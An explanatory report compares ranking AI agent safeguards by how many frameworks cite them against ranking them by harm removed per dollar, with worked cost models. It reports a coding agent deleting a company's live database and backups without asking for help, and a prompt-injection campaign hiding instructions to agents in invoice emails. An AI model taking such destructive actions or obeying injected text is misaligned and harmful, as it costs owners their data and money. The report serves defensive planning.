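# Ranking AI agent safeguards by standards coverage or by harm reduction

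## Two ways to rank safeguards for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools such as email, code or payments. Companies use agents to write software, process documents and answer customers. Because an agent acts on other systems, its failures can delete data or move money. A safeguard, which security texts call a control, is any measure meant to make such harm less likely or less severe. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists more than a hundred practices but does not give the cost of any of them.

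Few organisations can afford every safeguard on the list, so they need a way to decide which to adopt first. They can rank safeguards by how many published frameworks recommend them, or by how much harm each one removes for its cost. The two rankings can differ, so the choice between them can change which safeguards an organisation adopts before its money runs out.

### How agents cause harm

Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, observes the result and starts again. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to it. The definition in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also requires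 that humans check on the agent much less often than it acts. An early error can therefore affect many later steps before anyone notices.

Some of the harm comes from the agent's own mistakes. In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses, ran into a credential mismatch in a staging environment, where developers test changes. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent did not ask for help. In nine seconds, it deleted a storage volume that held the company's live database and backups. The crisis lasted 30 hours. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane, who had been using the agent at PocketOS, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway, the infrastructure provider, let a single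 call wipe a volume without confirmation, the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the access tokens were broad enough to let the agent reach from one environment into another.

Outsiders can also turn an agent against its owner. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. Syed and colleagues explain that this weakness is basic to current language models, which do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the firm Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026. Fraudsters sent fake invoices for around $88,000, mostly to financial controllers. The emails looked like an ordinary scam to a human reader, but they also carried a hidden instruction for any agent that summarised the inbox or acted on it. The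 instruction was in one-pixel white text, encoded in characters that do not normally display. The campaign is good evidence that criminals now write for agents as well as for people, but it does not show how much such attacks cost.

Finally, a user may deliberately direct an agent to do harm. Ubergizmo's *Single-Prompt Cyberattack* (2026) reports that criminals used autonomous AI tools to steal payment details from third-party payment platforms. The headline figure is 185,000 cards. Because the criminals were the users, restrictions on a victim's own agents would have done little. An organisation has more control over what its own staff can do. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical insider who asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both.

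### Families of safeguard

Most recommended safeguards fall into seven families. Narrow permissions limit the data and tools an agent can reach. Isolation keeps the agent in a closed-off environment, often called a sandbox, so that a failure does not spread. Human approval requires a person's consent before the agent takes a high-impact or irreversible action. Monitoring and logs record the agent's actions and raise an alert when its behaviour looks unusual. Testing exposes the agent to faults and staged attacks, ideally both before and after release. Rollback returns data or the agent to an earlier, sound state. Governance documents set out who may use the agent, who is responsible for the risk and who is accountable for the outcome.

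Reid and colleagues distinguish prevention controls, which act before a failure, from recovery controls, which limit the consequences once a failure is under way. A narrow access token is a prevention control, and a usable backup is a recovery control. Testing and logging are harder to place. Reid and colleagues treat testing as a check on whether other controls work, and logging as infrastructure on which other controls depend. A log prevents nothing unless someone reads it. This makes safeguards harder to score one at a time, because part of a good log's value shows up in the performance of the monitoring system or the recovery team.

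### Ranking by citations

A framework is a published standard, law, guideline or catalogue that recommends or requires safeguards. Once an organisation has chosen a set of frameworks, it can compute a citation count for each safeguard *i*:

c(i) = number of frameworks in the set that recommend safeguard i

The coverage ranking puts the safeguard with the highest c(i) first. If nine of ten frameworks recommend human approval and four recommend rollback, human approval ranks above rollback.

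This rule is easy to apply and check. It takes only reading and tallying, which a second person can repeat, and it needs no data on losses. It also pools the judgment of many authors, some of whom have seen incidents that no single company has, and if those authors err independently, their errors will partly cancel. The rule can also save a regulated firm work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes assessments that can satisfy evidence duties under several regimes at once. It includes a crosswalk, a table that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another, and human oversight appears in all four families of framework compared there. A bank that documents its oversight properly may therefore be able to reuse the same file for several regimes.

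However, the pooling argument is weaker than it looks because the sources often aren't independent. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026 as the work of six agencies. The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), is a separate web publication of essentially the same text. Every safeguard in that guidance therefore gains one citation if the tally counts texts, two if it counts publications, and six if it counts agencies. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls in August. The centre had co-written the May guidance, which already recommended all three, so counting its August advice as a new citation adds very little independent judgment.

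Citations also differ in how much they specify. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that four AI standards range from highly prescriptive to highly abstract. AIUC-1 prescribes specific technical safeguards against hallucinations (false statements that a model generates), while standards at the abstract end offer principles and pointers to further reading. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) similarly criticises the main international standards for clarifying what an organisation should govern without settling where to check an approval threshold or how to block an unsafe tool call. Two companies can therefore both adopt "human oversight" and get very different protection. Perhaps the most sensible approach is that of Syed and colleagues, who cite standards as evidence of what an instrument requires but decline to treat them as evidence that the requirement works.

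### Ranking by harm removed

Expected harm is the probability of each kind of incident times its loss, summed over all kinds in a period, usually a year. Where incidents are frequent, the expected number of incidents takes the place of the probability. The harm score of a safeguard is then:

h(i) = (expected harm without i − expected harm with i) / cost of i

The harm ranking puts the highest h(i) first. The other safeguards already in place stay fixed in both terms of the subtraction.

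*Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026) uses synthetic figures for an agent that takes 600 actions a day, or 219,000 a year. In this example, 1% of the actions are unsafe, and each unsafe action that gets through costs $200. Human reviewers check every action and catch 85% of the unsafe ones.

Without review: 219,000 × 0.01 × $200 = $438,000 a year  
With review: $438,000 × (1 − 0.85) = $65,700 a year

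Review removes $372,300 of expected harm. If the reviewers cost $150,000 a year (an assumed figure), h is about 2.5, so each dollar spent on review removes about $2.50 of expected harm. An h below 1 would mean the safeguard costs more than it saves.

In the same example, the effectiveness of human approval depends on the deployment, even though its citation count stays the same. The paper's scenario has reviewers who can handle at most 600 cases a day. If the agent's workload doubles to 1,200 and the reviewers sample half of it, they catch only 42.5% of unsafe actions. Expected harm with review rises to $503,700, well above the $300,000 a year that the imaginary firm is willing to accept. If the firm instead makes every action wait for approval, no action goes ahead unreviewed, but the queue grows by 600 cases a day.

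A safeguard's harm score also depends on which other safeguards the organisation already has. At PocketOS, a narrower token might have kept the agent out of production, and backups on a separate volume would have made the deletion far less damaging. Either measure would have been valuable on its own. If sound backups are already in place, the narrower token prevents less harm in that kind of accident, so its score is lower.

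The advantage of the harm ranking is that it targets the outcome itself. Reid and colleagues decline to prescribe a fixed set of controls because the right choice depends on the use, the organisation's exposure and the cost, and the same failure can justify very different controls in two deployments. A scheduling assistant and a clinical agent, for example, should have different lists of priorities. The harm score can also account for the main administrative benefit of the coverage ranking, since a firm can subtract any saving on audits from the cost of the safeguard.

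Ranking safeguards by harm reduction is difficult because somebody has to estimate how often each incident happens, how much it costs and how far the safeguard reduces either. *Belief at Risk* (2026) suggests a simple before-and-after comparison. If unauthorised actions fall from 100 a year to 20 after a firm introduces human approval, the control is 80% effective. This works if the firm has recorded many incidents and nothing else changed that year, but it is of little use for rare disasters, which most firms have never recorded. Public data do not fill the gap. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) collects 31 public loss events to get a sense of scale, including the $575 million Equifax settlement over a 2017 data breach, which long predates today's AI agents. None of the 31 is an insurance claim involving an AI agent, and the paper does not use them to estimate frequency.

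Tests on agents could supply some of the missing figures, but the Australian Signals Directorate warns that many evaluation methods are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. A harm score may therefore look precise but rest on a guess. In the example above, human review scores about 0.25 and is not worth its cost if the true share of unsafe actions is 0.1%, but scores about 5 and is well worth it if the share is 2%. The ranking is somewhat more reliable than the scores. When two safeguards act on the same unsafe actions, their scores rise and fall together as that share changes, so their order can stay the same even when nobody knows the share. This does not apply to safeguards against different kinds of incident.

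### Threat coverage

"Coverage" can also mean threat coverage, the share of a list of threats that a framework or a set of safeguards addresses. This is easy to confuse with citation counts, which come from a table showing which frameworks recommend each safeguard. A safeguard that every framework recommends might address only one threat, while a safeguard that only one framework recommends might address forty.

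*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) measures how well 16 frameworks cover threats to multi-agent systems. The researchers used generative AI to draft a list of threats, had an expert review it, and organised the result into 193 items. They scored each framework on each item on a three-point scale. The agent-security list from OWASP, a software-security organisation, scored highest, at 65.3%. The scores are the researchers' own judgments. They also report that no framework covers a majority of any single category of threat, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 65.3% unless they measured coverage differently for the two findings.

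Individual defences cover less. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) examines 12 defences for agents that connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, and finds that none covers more than 34% of the threats. The highest scorer, MCPSecBench, is an evaluation method that can reveal weaknesses but removes no harm until somebody fixes them. Threat coverage also gives a rare nuisance the same weight as a frequent catastrophe. It can help an organisation find threats it has overlooked, but it cannot replace either ranking.

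### Evidence that can decide between the rules

The choice depends largely on whether the most-cited safeguards also remove the most harm per dollar, which is an empirical question. If they do, an organisation can use the coverage ranking without estimating harm. If coverage, c(i), and harm reduction, h(i), are only loosely related, ranking by coverage leads the organisation to spend money on safeguards that remove less harm than others it could have bought.

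Counting how often real frameworks cite each safeguard can show whether the counts separate safeguards or leave most of them tied. Economic models of security spending can be used to calculate how much protection an organisation loses when it funds safeguards in the wrong order. Loss data from firms can show whether companies with a given safeguard suffer fewer incidents. Compliance studies can show what organisations do when rules determine their spending, including whether a safeguard adopted to satisfy an auditor ever becomes part of daily work. For agents, the most direct evidence comes from controlled tests, in which researchers run the same attacks with and without a safeguard and compare the attack success rate, the share of attacks that make the agent do what the attacker wants. Incident records can indicate which failures happen outside the laboratory, and expert surveys can provide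 estimates where there are few records.

Most of the field evidence comes from ordinary cybersecurity, and it will apply to agents better for some safeguards than for others. Backups protect data in much the same way whether a burglar, a virus or an agent destroys the original. Evidence on human approval will apply less well, because an agent can generate requests faster than any person can read them.

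## Counts from the standards: what frameworks recommend and how often

To compute a citation count, someone has to choose a set of frameworks and decide which of their passages recommend the same safeguard. Even choosing frameworks for agent safeguards is hard, because the best-known AI standards date from 2023, before companies used agents widely, and the newer documents vary greatly in scope and in how finished they are.

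### Agent frameworks in late 2026

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, publishes a general catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53 and is preparing overlays that adapt those controls to particular kinds of system. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists single agents and multi-agent systems among five proposed use cases. (An executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but the systems are the same.) When NIST updated the page on 20 October 2026, it offered only an outline for predictive AI and no overlay for agents, so anyone who includes the agent overlays in a tally today is counting planned guidance.

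In October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The preparations include giving an agent no more access than its task needs, restricting its network connections to an approved list, and building a way to stop it quickly. The agencies advise organisations to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in the controls around them. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the document for leaving victims dangerously exposed, although one of the ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties.

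This document is a poor fit for a company that only wants to use agents, because NIST, NSA and CISA wrote it mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They say it may also apply to deployers. It covers only incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. An agent that obeys a prompt injection is following an attacker's instructions, so the injection doesn't count as the primary cause of such an incident. A low count of prompt injection defences in this document may therefore reflect its scope rather than doubt about the defences.

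The six-agency guidance from May is also voluntary, but it addresses ordinary users of agents directly. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition sorts the risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and suggest that organisations consider cutting back or eliminating low-value processes instead of handing them to an agent. That could be the cheapest safeguard, but a tally of controls will probably leave it out because it isn't a control in the usual sense.

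OWASP's agentic list catalogues risks, such as the hijacking of an agent's goals, so it can add to a safeguard's citation count only if the person doing the tally decides which safeguards answer which risks. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matching is risky. It presents a model that grades how well developers have engineered a released agent. One of the model's 40 checks is whether the agent keeps untrusted input separate from instructions, but *AgentStripes* warns that a high rating on this check is not evidence that the agent resists goal hijacking.

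A framework from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, comes closer to a harm ranking. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) starts from what an agent can do, such as search the web or run code, and identifies the risks that come with each capability. An organisation using the framework scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, drops those below its chosen thresholds, and adopts the controls attached to the rest. In the paper's example, a hypothetical research agent has 38 applicable risks, of which 10 pass the thresholds, and those 10 lead to 17 controls. Prompt injection through malicious websites scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood.

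Khoo and colleagues also divide controls into three levels. Organisations must adopt "cardinal" controls, should adopt or adapt "standard" ones, and are advised to add "best practice" controls for high-risk systems. A citation count omits this information, since a control at any level counts as one citation. The framework is still not a harm ranking, because its scores are judgments on a five-point scale and do not include the cost of the controls. Khoo and colleagues leave empirical validation of the risks and controls to future work.

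Finally, ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes it as voluntary but certifiable, with 38 controls under nine objectives. A certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year. The standard governs the organisation's processes rather than any particular system, so two certified companies could give their agents very different permissions. Dhiman sees a widening gap between the standard and agentic AI.

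### How a crosswalk produces the counts

Frameworks use different words for similar things, so a tally needs a crosswalk. Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025), in *The Unified Control Framework*, offer a good example. They work at Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, and their framework has 42 controls and about 50 risk scenarios. The procedure for getting from legal texts to a citation count is as follows:

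1. Rewrite each passage of a law or standard as a short requirement in plain language, with a reference to the original.
2. Match each requirement to the smallest set of controls that would satisfy it.
3. For each control, list the frameworks whose requirements lead to it.
4. Count each framework once.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to draw up technical documentation. Eisenberg and colleagues match this requirement to a control called "Establish AI system documentation framework". The control also supports documentation requirements in Colorado's AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, so its citation count across these three frameworks is 3. However, Dhiman reports that Colorado repealed and replaced its act in 2026. Someone now has to check the new act before keeping that citation, even though documentation works as well as it did before.

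A crosswalk like this contains almost no information about harm. Eisenberg and colleagues also link controls to risks, but they assume only that each control has a non-negligible effect on its linked risks. The size of the effect depends on context and on how well the organisation implements the control. A control that halves a risk and one that reduces it by 2% could therefore get the same link.

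The hardest step is deciding when two requirements are the same. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) gives unusually explicit rules for this. It covers AI in transport systems, not agents, but the problem is the same. It takes 55 requirements from ISO/IEC 42001, 37 from the EU AI Act and 62 from NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and condenses these 154 into 12 controls.

For each pair of requirements, Butt and colleagues ask whether both demand the same action on the same object. If so, they merge the two. They then ask whether a single document could prove compliance with both, and whether meeting one requirement always means meeting the other. The answers determine what evidence the merged control needs and how strict it has to be. Butt and colleagues made separate controls for checking that a dataset is complete and checking it for unfair bias because these are different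 actions on the same object, though a less strict reader could easily have merged them.

Butt and colleagues have not yet tested whether independent readers would make the same matches. Their software confirms that every requirement links to a control, but it cannot check whether the links are right. Naik and colleagues were much more cautious about matching. They compared their agent checks with standards in a 36-row crosswalk and classed no row as directly mapped, because they had no evidence of conformity. So the number of citations a safeguard gets depends partly on how much similarity the reader requires for a match.

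Dhiman makes a more basic objection, that crosswalks between individual controls are incomplete and in places misleading because the frameworks regulate different things. The EU AI Act is binding law about AI systems and the companies that supply or use them. NIST's framework is voluntary guidance on managing risk over a system's life, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages itself. "Risk management" may appear in all three without referring to the same measure. This matters less to a compliance team, which has to satisfy each framework anyway, than to someone who treats the three citations as evidence that the measure works.

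### Splitting and merging safeguards

Stanford Law School's *From Principles to Practice* (2026) describes a table of 48 controls for responsible AI. Eisenberg and colleagues list 42, and Butt and colleagues list 12. These catalogues differ in scope, but much of the difference in counts comes from how finely each one divides its controls.

Butt and colleagues varied that level in their own crosswalk. Each of their 12 original controls draws on all three frameworks. When they merged all requirements about the same object, they got 8 controls, and each again drew on all three. When they allowed merging only within a single framework, they got 36 controls, each of which drew on one framework by construction. Every control therefore has a citation count of 3 in the first two versions and 1 in the third. Because all the controls tie within each version, the coverage ranking would not help an organisation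 that could afford only half of them decide which half to choose.

Where counts do differ, merging can change the order. If A and B are two safeguards, the citation count of a combined safeguard is:

c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B) − c(A and B)

Here c(A and B) is the number of frameworks that recommend both. The combined count is never lower than the larger of the two original counts, so broad safeguards have an advantage over narrow ones.

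Merging two safeguards can move them up the coverage ranking but give them a lower harm score than one of them had alone. Suppose that out of ten frameworks, four recommend human approval of payments, four others recommend a monthly review of the agent's logs, and five recommend rollback, which puts rollback first in the coverage ranking. Approval removes $90,000 of expected harm and costs $30,000, so its harm score is 3. The monthly review removes $10,000 and costs $20,000, so its score is 0.5. (All of these figures are invented.) If somebody merges approval and review into "human oversight", the combined safeguard has eight citations and moves ahead of rollback, but its harm score is $100,000 / $50,000 = 2, which is lower than the score for approval alone.

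If neither safeguard affects how well the other works, the harm score of a bundle lies between the scores of its parts. Merging can therefore hide a good safeguard among weaker ones, but it can't make the bundle score better than its best part. A bundle can, however, have a higher citation count than any of its parts, so an organisation that uses the coverage ranking should at least settle its list of safeguards before counting, and describe each one specifically enough that somebody could buy it.

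### What the MIT scan found

The largest of these counts comes from Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, a project led from MIT. They extracted 831 mitigations, their word for safeguards, from 13 widely discussed documents published between 2023 and 2025, and sorted them into 23 subcategories. The following table shows eight of these subcategories.

| Subcategory | Mitigations | Documents (out of 13) |
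|---|---:|---:|
| Testing and auditing | 127 | 12 |
| Risk management | 125 | 13 |
| Data governance | 57 | 7 |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 50 | 9 |
| Model and infrastructure security | 32 | 11 |
| Incident response and recovery | 30 | 9 |
| Access management | 23 | 7 |
| Staged deployment | 8 | 5 |

The two columns give different rankings. Data governance is third by number of mitigations but joint twelfth by number of documents, while model and infrastructure security is ninth by mitigations and joint third by documents. The document column is the citation count defined earlier. The mitigation column also depends on how finely each document divides its advice. Two long documents, NIST's profile for generative AI (203 mitigations) and a British government paper (170), supply 45% of the total, while California's Senate Bill 1047 supplies 10 mitigations.

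Technical and security measures make up only 12% of the mitigations in the scan, although 12 of the 13 documents recommend at least one. Most of the separate items concern governance, operations and disclosure, perhaps partly because these areas are easier to divide into many small recommendations.

The counts near the top of the document column are little help in deciding what to buy first. All 13 documents recommend risk management, and 12 recommend testing and auditing. Four subcategories tie at 11: model and infrastructure security, safety decision frameworks (commitments about when to develop or release a model), risk disclosure, and incident reporting. An organisation with money for four safeguards could not use the counts to choose which two of these to fund, even though securing a server and publishing a risk report prevent harm in very different ways. Of the 23 subcategories, 17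 have the same document count as at least one other.

Some near-universal items are also vague. Saeri and colleagues found that the documents define risk management inconsistently. They cite a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues in which 26% of AI experts answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management. Presumably many did not know what the term meant. A label that broad can appear in every framework even if the frameworks recommend no specific action in common.

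A low count is also hard to interpret. Staged deployment, which means releasing a system step by step and checking that it is safe before each expansion, accounts for only 8 of the 831 mitigations. Experts may consider it unimportant, they may have neglected it, or it may take few words to describe. Saeri and colleagues say that frequency does not necessarily reflect importance or how many organisations have adopted a measure. They also did not evaluate the mitigations' effectiveness, cost or interactions. A harm score depends mostly on this information, so the scan cannot show whether popular safeguards are worth their cost.

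The scan applies only partly to agents. Its documents mostly concern companies that develop or deploy the most capable general-purpose models, and the researchers chose the documents for their prominence instead of searching systematically. Its categories do not always fit agents either. "Access management" covers who may use an AI system and for what purpose, but there is no separate subcategory for limits on what the system itself can reach, such as the narrow permissions that might have prevented the PocketOS deletion. The newer agent documents put much more weight on these limits, and both the six-agency guidance and the October practices call for organisations to restrict an agent's access.

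### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

Measuring threat coverage avoids some of these problems because it starts from what can go wrong. The most detailed attempt for multi-agent systems is Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of 16 frameworks, in which OWASP's agentic list scored highest, at 65.3%. But the comparison's method makes its percentages hard to rely on.

The researchers first wrote a technical description of agent systems, thousands of pages long. They then prompted a generative AI model to find threats in each part of it, which produced about 1,700 candidates. One person with an Nvidia certification in agentic AI did the first expert review. The final phase, a survey of the literature on each threat, was still under way when they published. The paper, written in response to a NIST request for information, reads more like an initial survey than a finished measurement.

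The choice of threats also affects which frameworks score well. The model was prompted to explain how each threat differed from risks already documented for simpler AI systems, and to avoid repeating what NIST's publications already address. This makes sense for finding gaps, but it means frameworks get little credit for covering familiar risks thoroughly, and it puts NIST's own frameworks at a particular disadvantage. The low scores therefore show that frameworks lag behind on new multi-agent threats, but they don't show that frameworks miss most of what could go wrong with an agent.

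The scoring scale probably explains the apparent contradiction between OWASP's total of 65.3% and the finding that no framework covers a majority of any category. Nguyen and colleagues treat an average of 2 as the minimum they would expect, which suggests that scores run from 1 to 3. If they calculated coverage by dividing the average score by 3, 65.3% corresponds to an average of 1.96, which is just below 2, and the two statements would be compatible.

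If this is right, the percentages are misleadingly high. A framework that ignored every threat would score 1 on each, or 33.3%. On a scale where ignoring everything counts as 0% and full coverage as 100%, OWASP's result would be:

(1.96 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 48%

By the same calculation, the average framework would cover about 12% of the non-determinism category (an agent behaving differently on the same input), which has a mean score of 1.231. For data leakage, with a mean of 1.340, the figure would be 17%. This calculation fits the published numbers, but the paper's abstract does not give the formula. A difference of a few percentage points in these scores is not a good reason to choose one framework over another.

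The threat list also has the splitting problem. One entry covers tools whose activity is hidden from users in several kinds of interface, and another covers the same weakness in inline suggestions. A framework that addresses hidden tool use could therefore get credit twice. Merging the two entries would change the coverage score but would not make anyone more or less secure.

### Why sixteen citations are not sixteen votes

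A simple model shows how much shared errors weaken the pooling argument for citation counts. Suppose that each framework's judgment of a safeguard equals its true value plus an error, that all the errors have the same variance s², and that any two of them have correlation r. The average of n such judgments has a variance of:

s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m fully independent judgments would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of votes:

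m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the 16 frameworks' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the frameworks provide 16 / 8.5, or about 1.9, effective votes. A correlation of 0.1 gives 6.4, and independent errors give 16. When the correlation r is above zero, the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/r, however many frameworks there are, so a correlation of 0.5 sets a ceiling of 2.

The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and r is hard to measure because nobody knows the true value of most safeguards. But the correlation is probably well above zero, because the documents share contributors and sources. CISA and the NSA helped write both the six-agency guidance and the October practices. The October practices explicitly build on NIST's existing cybersecurity framework, and the planned overlays will draw on at least four earlier NIST publications. Eisenberg and colleagues based their list of risks on MIT's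 AI Risk Repository, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and a risk atlas from IBM. The MIT scan counts their framework as one of its 13 documents, alongside NIST's profile for generative AI. Peter Slattery, the lead author of the MIT repository, also co-wrote the scan.

This does not prove that the frameworks are wrong. Two groups may both recommend backups because backups work, and a tally should reflect that agreement. The formula concerns shared errors, such as when one group copies another's mistaken assumption. Shared text and shared authors make such errors more likely, but they don't determine the value of r. A copied recommendation could also add some information if the second group checked it against its own incidents before adopting it.

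Even so, the correlation makes differences in the counts much less reliable. Suppose that 8 of 16 frameworks recommend a safeguard. If we treat the frameworks as a random sample of expert judgment, the standard error of that 50% share is 12.5 percentage points when the votes are independent, but about 36 points with only 1.9 effective votes. We then can't reliably distinguish a safeguard with 8 citations from one with 12, and ranking the second above the first would be mostly guesswork.

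Adding more frameworks of the same kind barely helps. At a correlation of 0.5, going from 16 frameworks to 32 raises the effective number of votes from 1.88 to 1.94. A source whose errors were unrelated to theirs, such as an insurer's claims data, would add one whole vote if the tally weighted it correctly.

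## Economic theory: how much to spend on one risk

An organisation that ranks safeguards by citation count cannot tell when it has spent enough on a risk, because the count contains no dollar amounts. The standard economic method for setting the amount to spend comes from *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). Gordon and Loeb worked out how much a firm should spend to protect one set of information, such as a customer list, from one threat. They had ordinary computer systems in mind but note that the model could help with other assets too.

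### The Gordon-Loeb model

The model has four ingredients:

- v, the vulnerability, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra on security.
- L, the potential loss, is the loss from a successful attack times the probability that an attack occurs. If a breach would cost $2 million and the chance of an attack is 50%, L is $1 million.
- z is the extra spending on security.
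- S(z, v), the breach function, is the probability that an attack succeeds once the firm has spent z.

Without extra spending, expected harm is vL. For an agent, the attack might be a prompt injection, and v would be the probability that the agent follows the injected instructions.

Gordon and Loeb make three assumptions about S. A system with no vulnerability stays that way whatever the firm spends. If the firm spends nothing, S equals v. More spending always lowers S, but each dollar lowers it by less than the one before, and S approaches zero without ever reaching it.

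The net benefit of spending z is the expected harm it removes minus its cost:

(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

The firm should keep spending until one more dollar removes exactly one dollar of expected harm. If z* is the best amount and S_z is the rate at which S changes with spending, this condition is:

−S_z(z*, v) × L = 1

Spending in this model makes attacks less likely to succeed. The model also applies to backups and rollback, which reduce the loss instead, because only the product of S and L enters the formula. A safeguard that halves the loss therefore has the same value as one that halves the probability.

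### A worked example

To get a number out of the model, a firm needs a formula for S. Gordon and Loeb examine two, which can be called the proportional and the exponential function:

Proportional: S = v / (az + 1)^b, with a > 0 and b ≥ 1  
Exponential: S = v^(az + 1), with a > 0

A larger a or b means that each dollar buys more protection. For the proportional function with b = 1, an extra dollar removes vaL / (az + 1)² dollars of expected harm. Setting this equal to 1 gives:

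(az* + 1)² = vaL  
z* = (√(vaL) − 1) / a

If vaL is 1 or less, even the first dollar removes no more than a dollar of harm, and the firm should spend nothing.

Suppose that a company's agent processes invoices, with v = 0.6, L = $1,000,000 and a = 0.00001. This value of a means that spending $100,000 halves the probability of a successful attack. (The figures are illustrative.) Then vaL = 6, and:

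Expected harm without spending: 0.6 × $1,000,000 = $600,000  
Optimal spending: (2.449 − 1) / 0.00001 = about $144,900  
Remaining expected harm: $600,000 / 2.449 = about $244,900

Spending and remaining harm add up to about $389,900, compared with $600,000 if the company does nothing. The company leaves a large risk in place because removing more of it would cost more than it would save.

This spending has a harm score of ($600,000 − $244,900) / $144,900, or about 2.45, even though the last dollar removes only one dollar of harm. A high harm score for past spending is therefore not a reason to spend more on the same risk.

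A rough budget is good enough here, provided that the company has the right breach function. If it spends $100,000 or $200,000 instead of the optimal amount, the total is $400,000 either way, only about $10,100 above the minimum.

Percia David, Mermoud and Gilliard (2021) argue in *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* that more productive defences can lower optimal spending. In the example, doubling *a* to 0.00002 lowers optimal spending to about $123,200 and remaining harm to $173,200. But if the available defences are poor, improving them can justify spending more. Raising *a* from 0.000002 to 0.000005 increases optimal spending from about $47,700 to $146,400.

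### Why the most vulnerable system may deserve less

Spending the most on the system that attackers can breach most easily is optimal under the proportional function but not under the exponential function. The following table uses the same L and a as before.

| Vulnerability v | Expected harm without spending | Optimal spending, proportional | Optimal spending, exponential |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
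| 0.2 | $200,000 | $41,400 | $72,600 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $144,900 | $219,300 |
| 0.8 | $800,000 | $182,800 | $259,700 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

The difference comes from the cost of protection. Under the proportional function, halving the probability of a breach costs $100,000 for every system. Under the exponential function, it costs about $135,700 when v is 0.6 but $657,900 when v is 0.9. At v = 0.9, the first dollar removes only 95 cents of expected harm, so it isn't worth spending.

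Gordon and Loeb give the example of a firm that wants to keep the planned sale of a business unit secret. So many people could leak the news that even mild protection may cost too much. An agent that has to read whatever strangers send it may be in a similar position, although nobody can tell from the Gordon-Loeb model alone.

*Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) shows that spending should never fall as vulnerability rises if an extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach by at least as much in a more vulnerable system as in a less vulnerable one. The exponential function does not meet this condition when v is close to 1.

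This is a problem for any organisation that ranks its risks by severity, meaning the expected harm before it spends anything. Such a ranking puts the system with v = 0.9 at the top, even though it would get no money under the exponential function. The Singapore framework described earlier has a similar weakness, since it selects risks by impact and likelihood before considering what the controls can achieve. A coverage ranking does not reflect the difference, because citation counts do not depend on v.

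An organisation that spends nothing on protection may still be able to reduce the $900,000 of expected harm. The model treats the threat and the potential loss as fixed, but an organisation can often change both, for example by lowering the agent's payment limit or taking it off the task. The six-agency advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks makes sense in this case.

### The 37% rule and its exceptions

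Gordon and Loeb proved that, for both functions, optimal spending is always less than 1/e of expected harm, or about 37%. In the worked example, this ceiling is about $220,700. Under the proportional function with b = 1, optimal spending never exceeds 25% of expected harm. Under the exponential function, it comes very close to the ceiling, at $219,300 when v is 0.6.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the rule holds for every breach function that meets their assumptions. Lelarge proved that it holds whenever S never rises with spending and is log-convex, meaning that each extra dollar cuts the remaining probability by the same percentage as the previous dollar or a smaller one.

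The proof is short. Let R be the expected harm that remains at the optimum, and let u = z*/R. At the optimum, one more dollar removes one dollar of harm, which is a fraction 1/R of what remains. Log-convexity means that every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. Going back from z* to zero spending must therefore multiply the harm by at least e^u:

vL ≥ R × e^u  
z* / (vL) ≤ u × e^(−u) ≤ 1/e

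The last step holds because u × e^(−u) reaches its highest value, 1/e, when u = 1.

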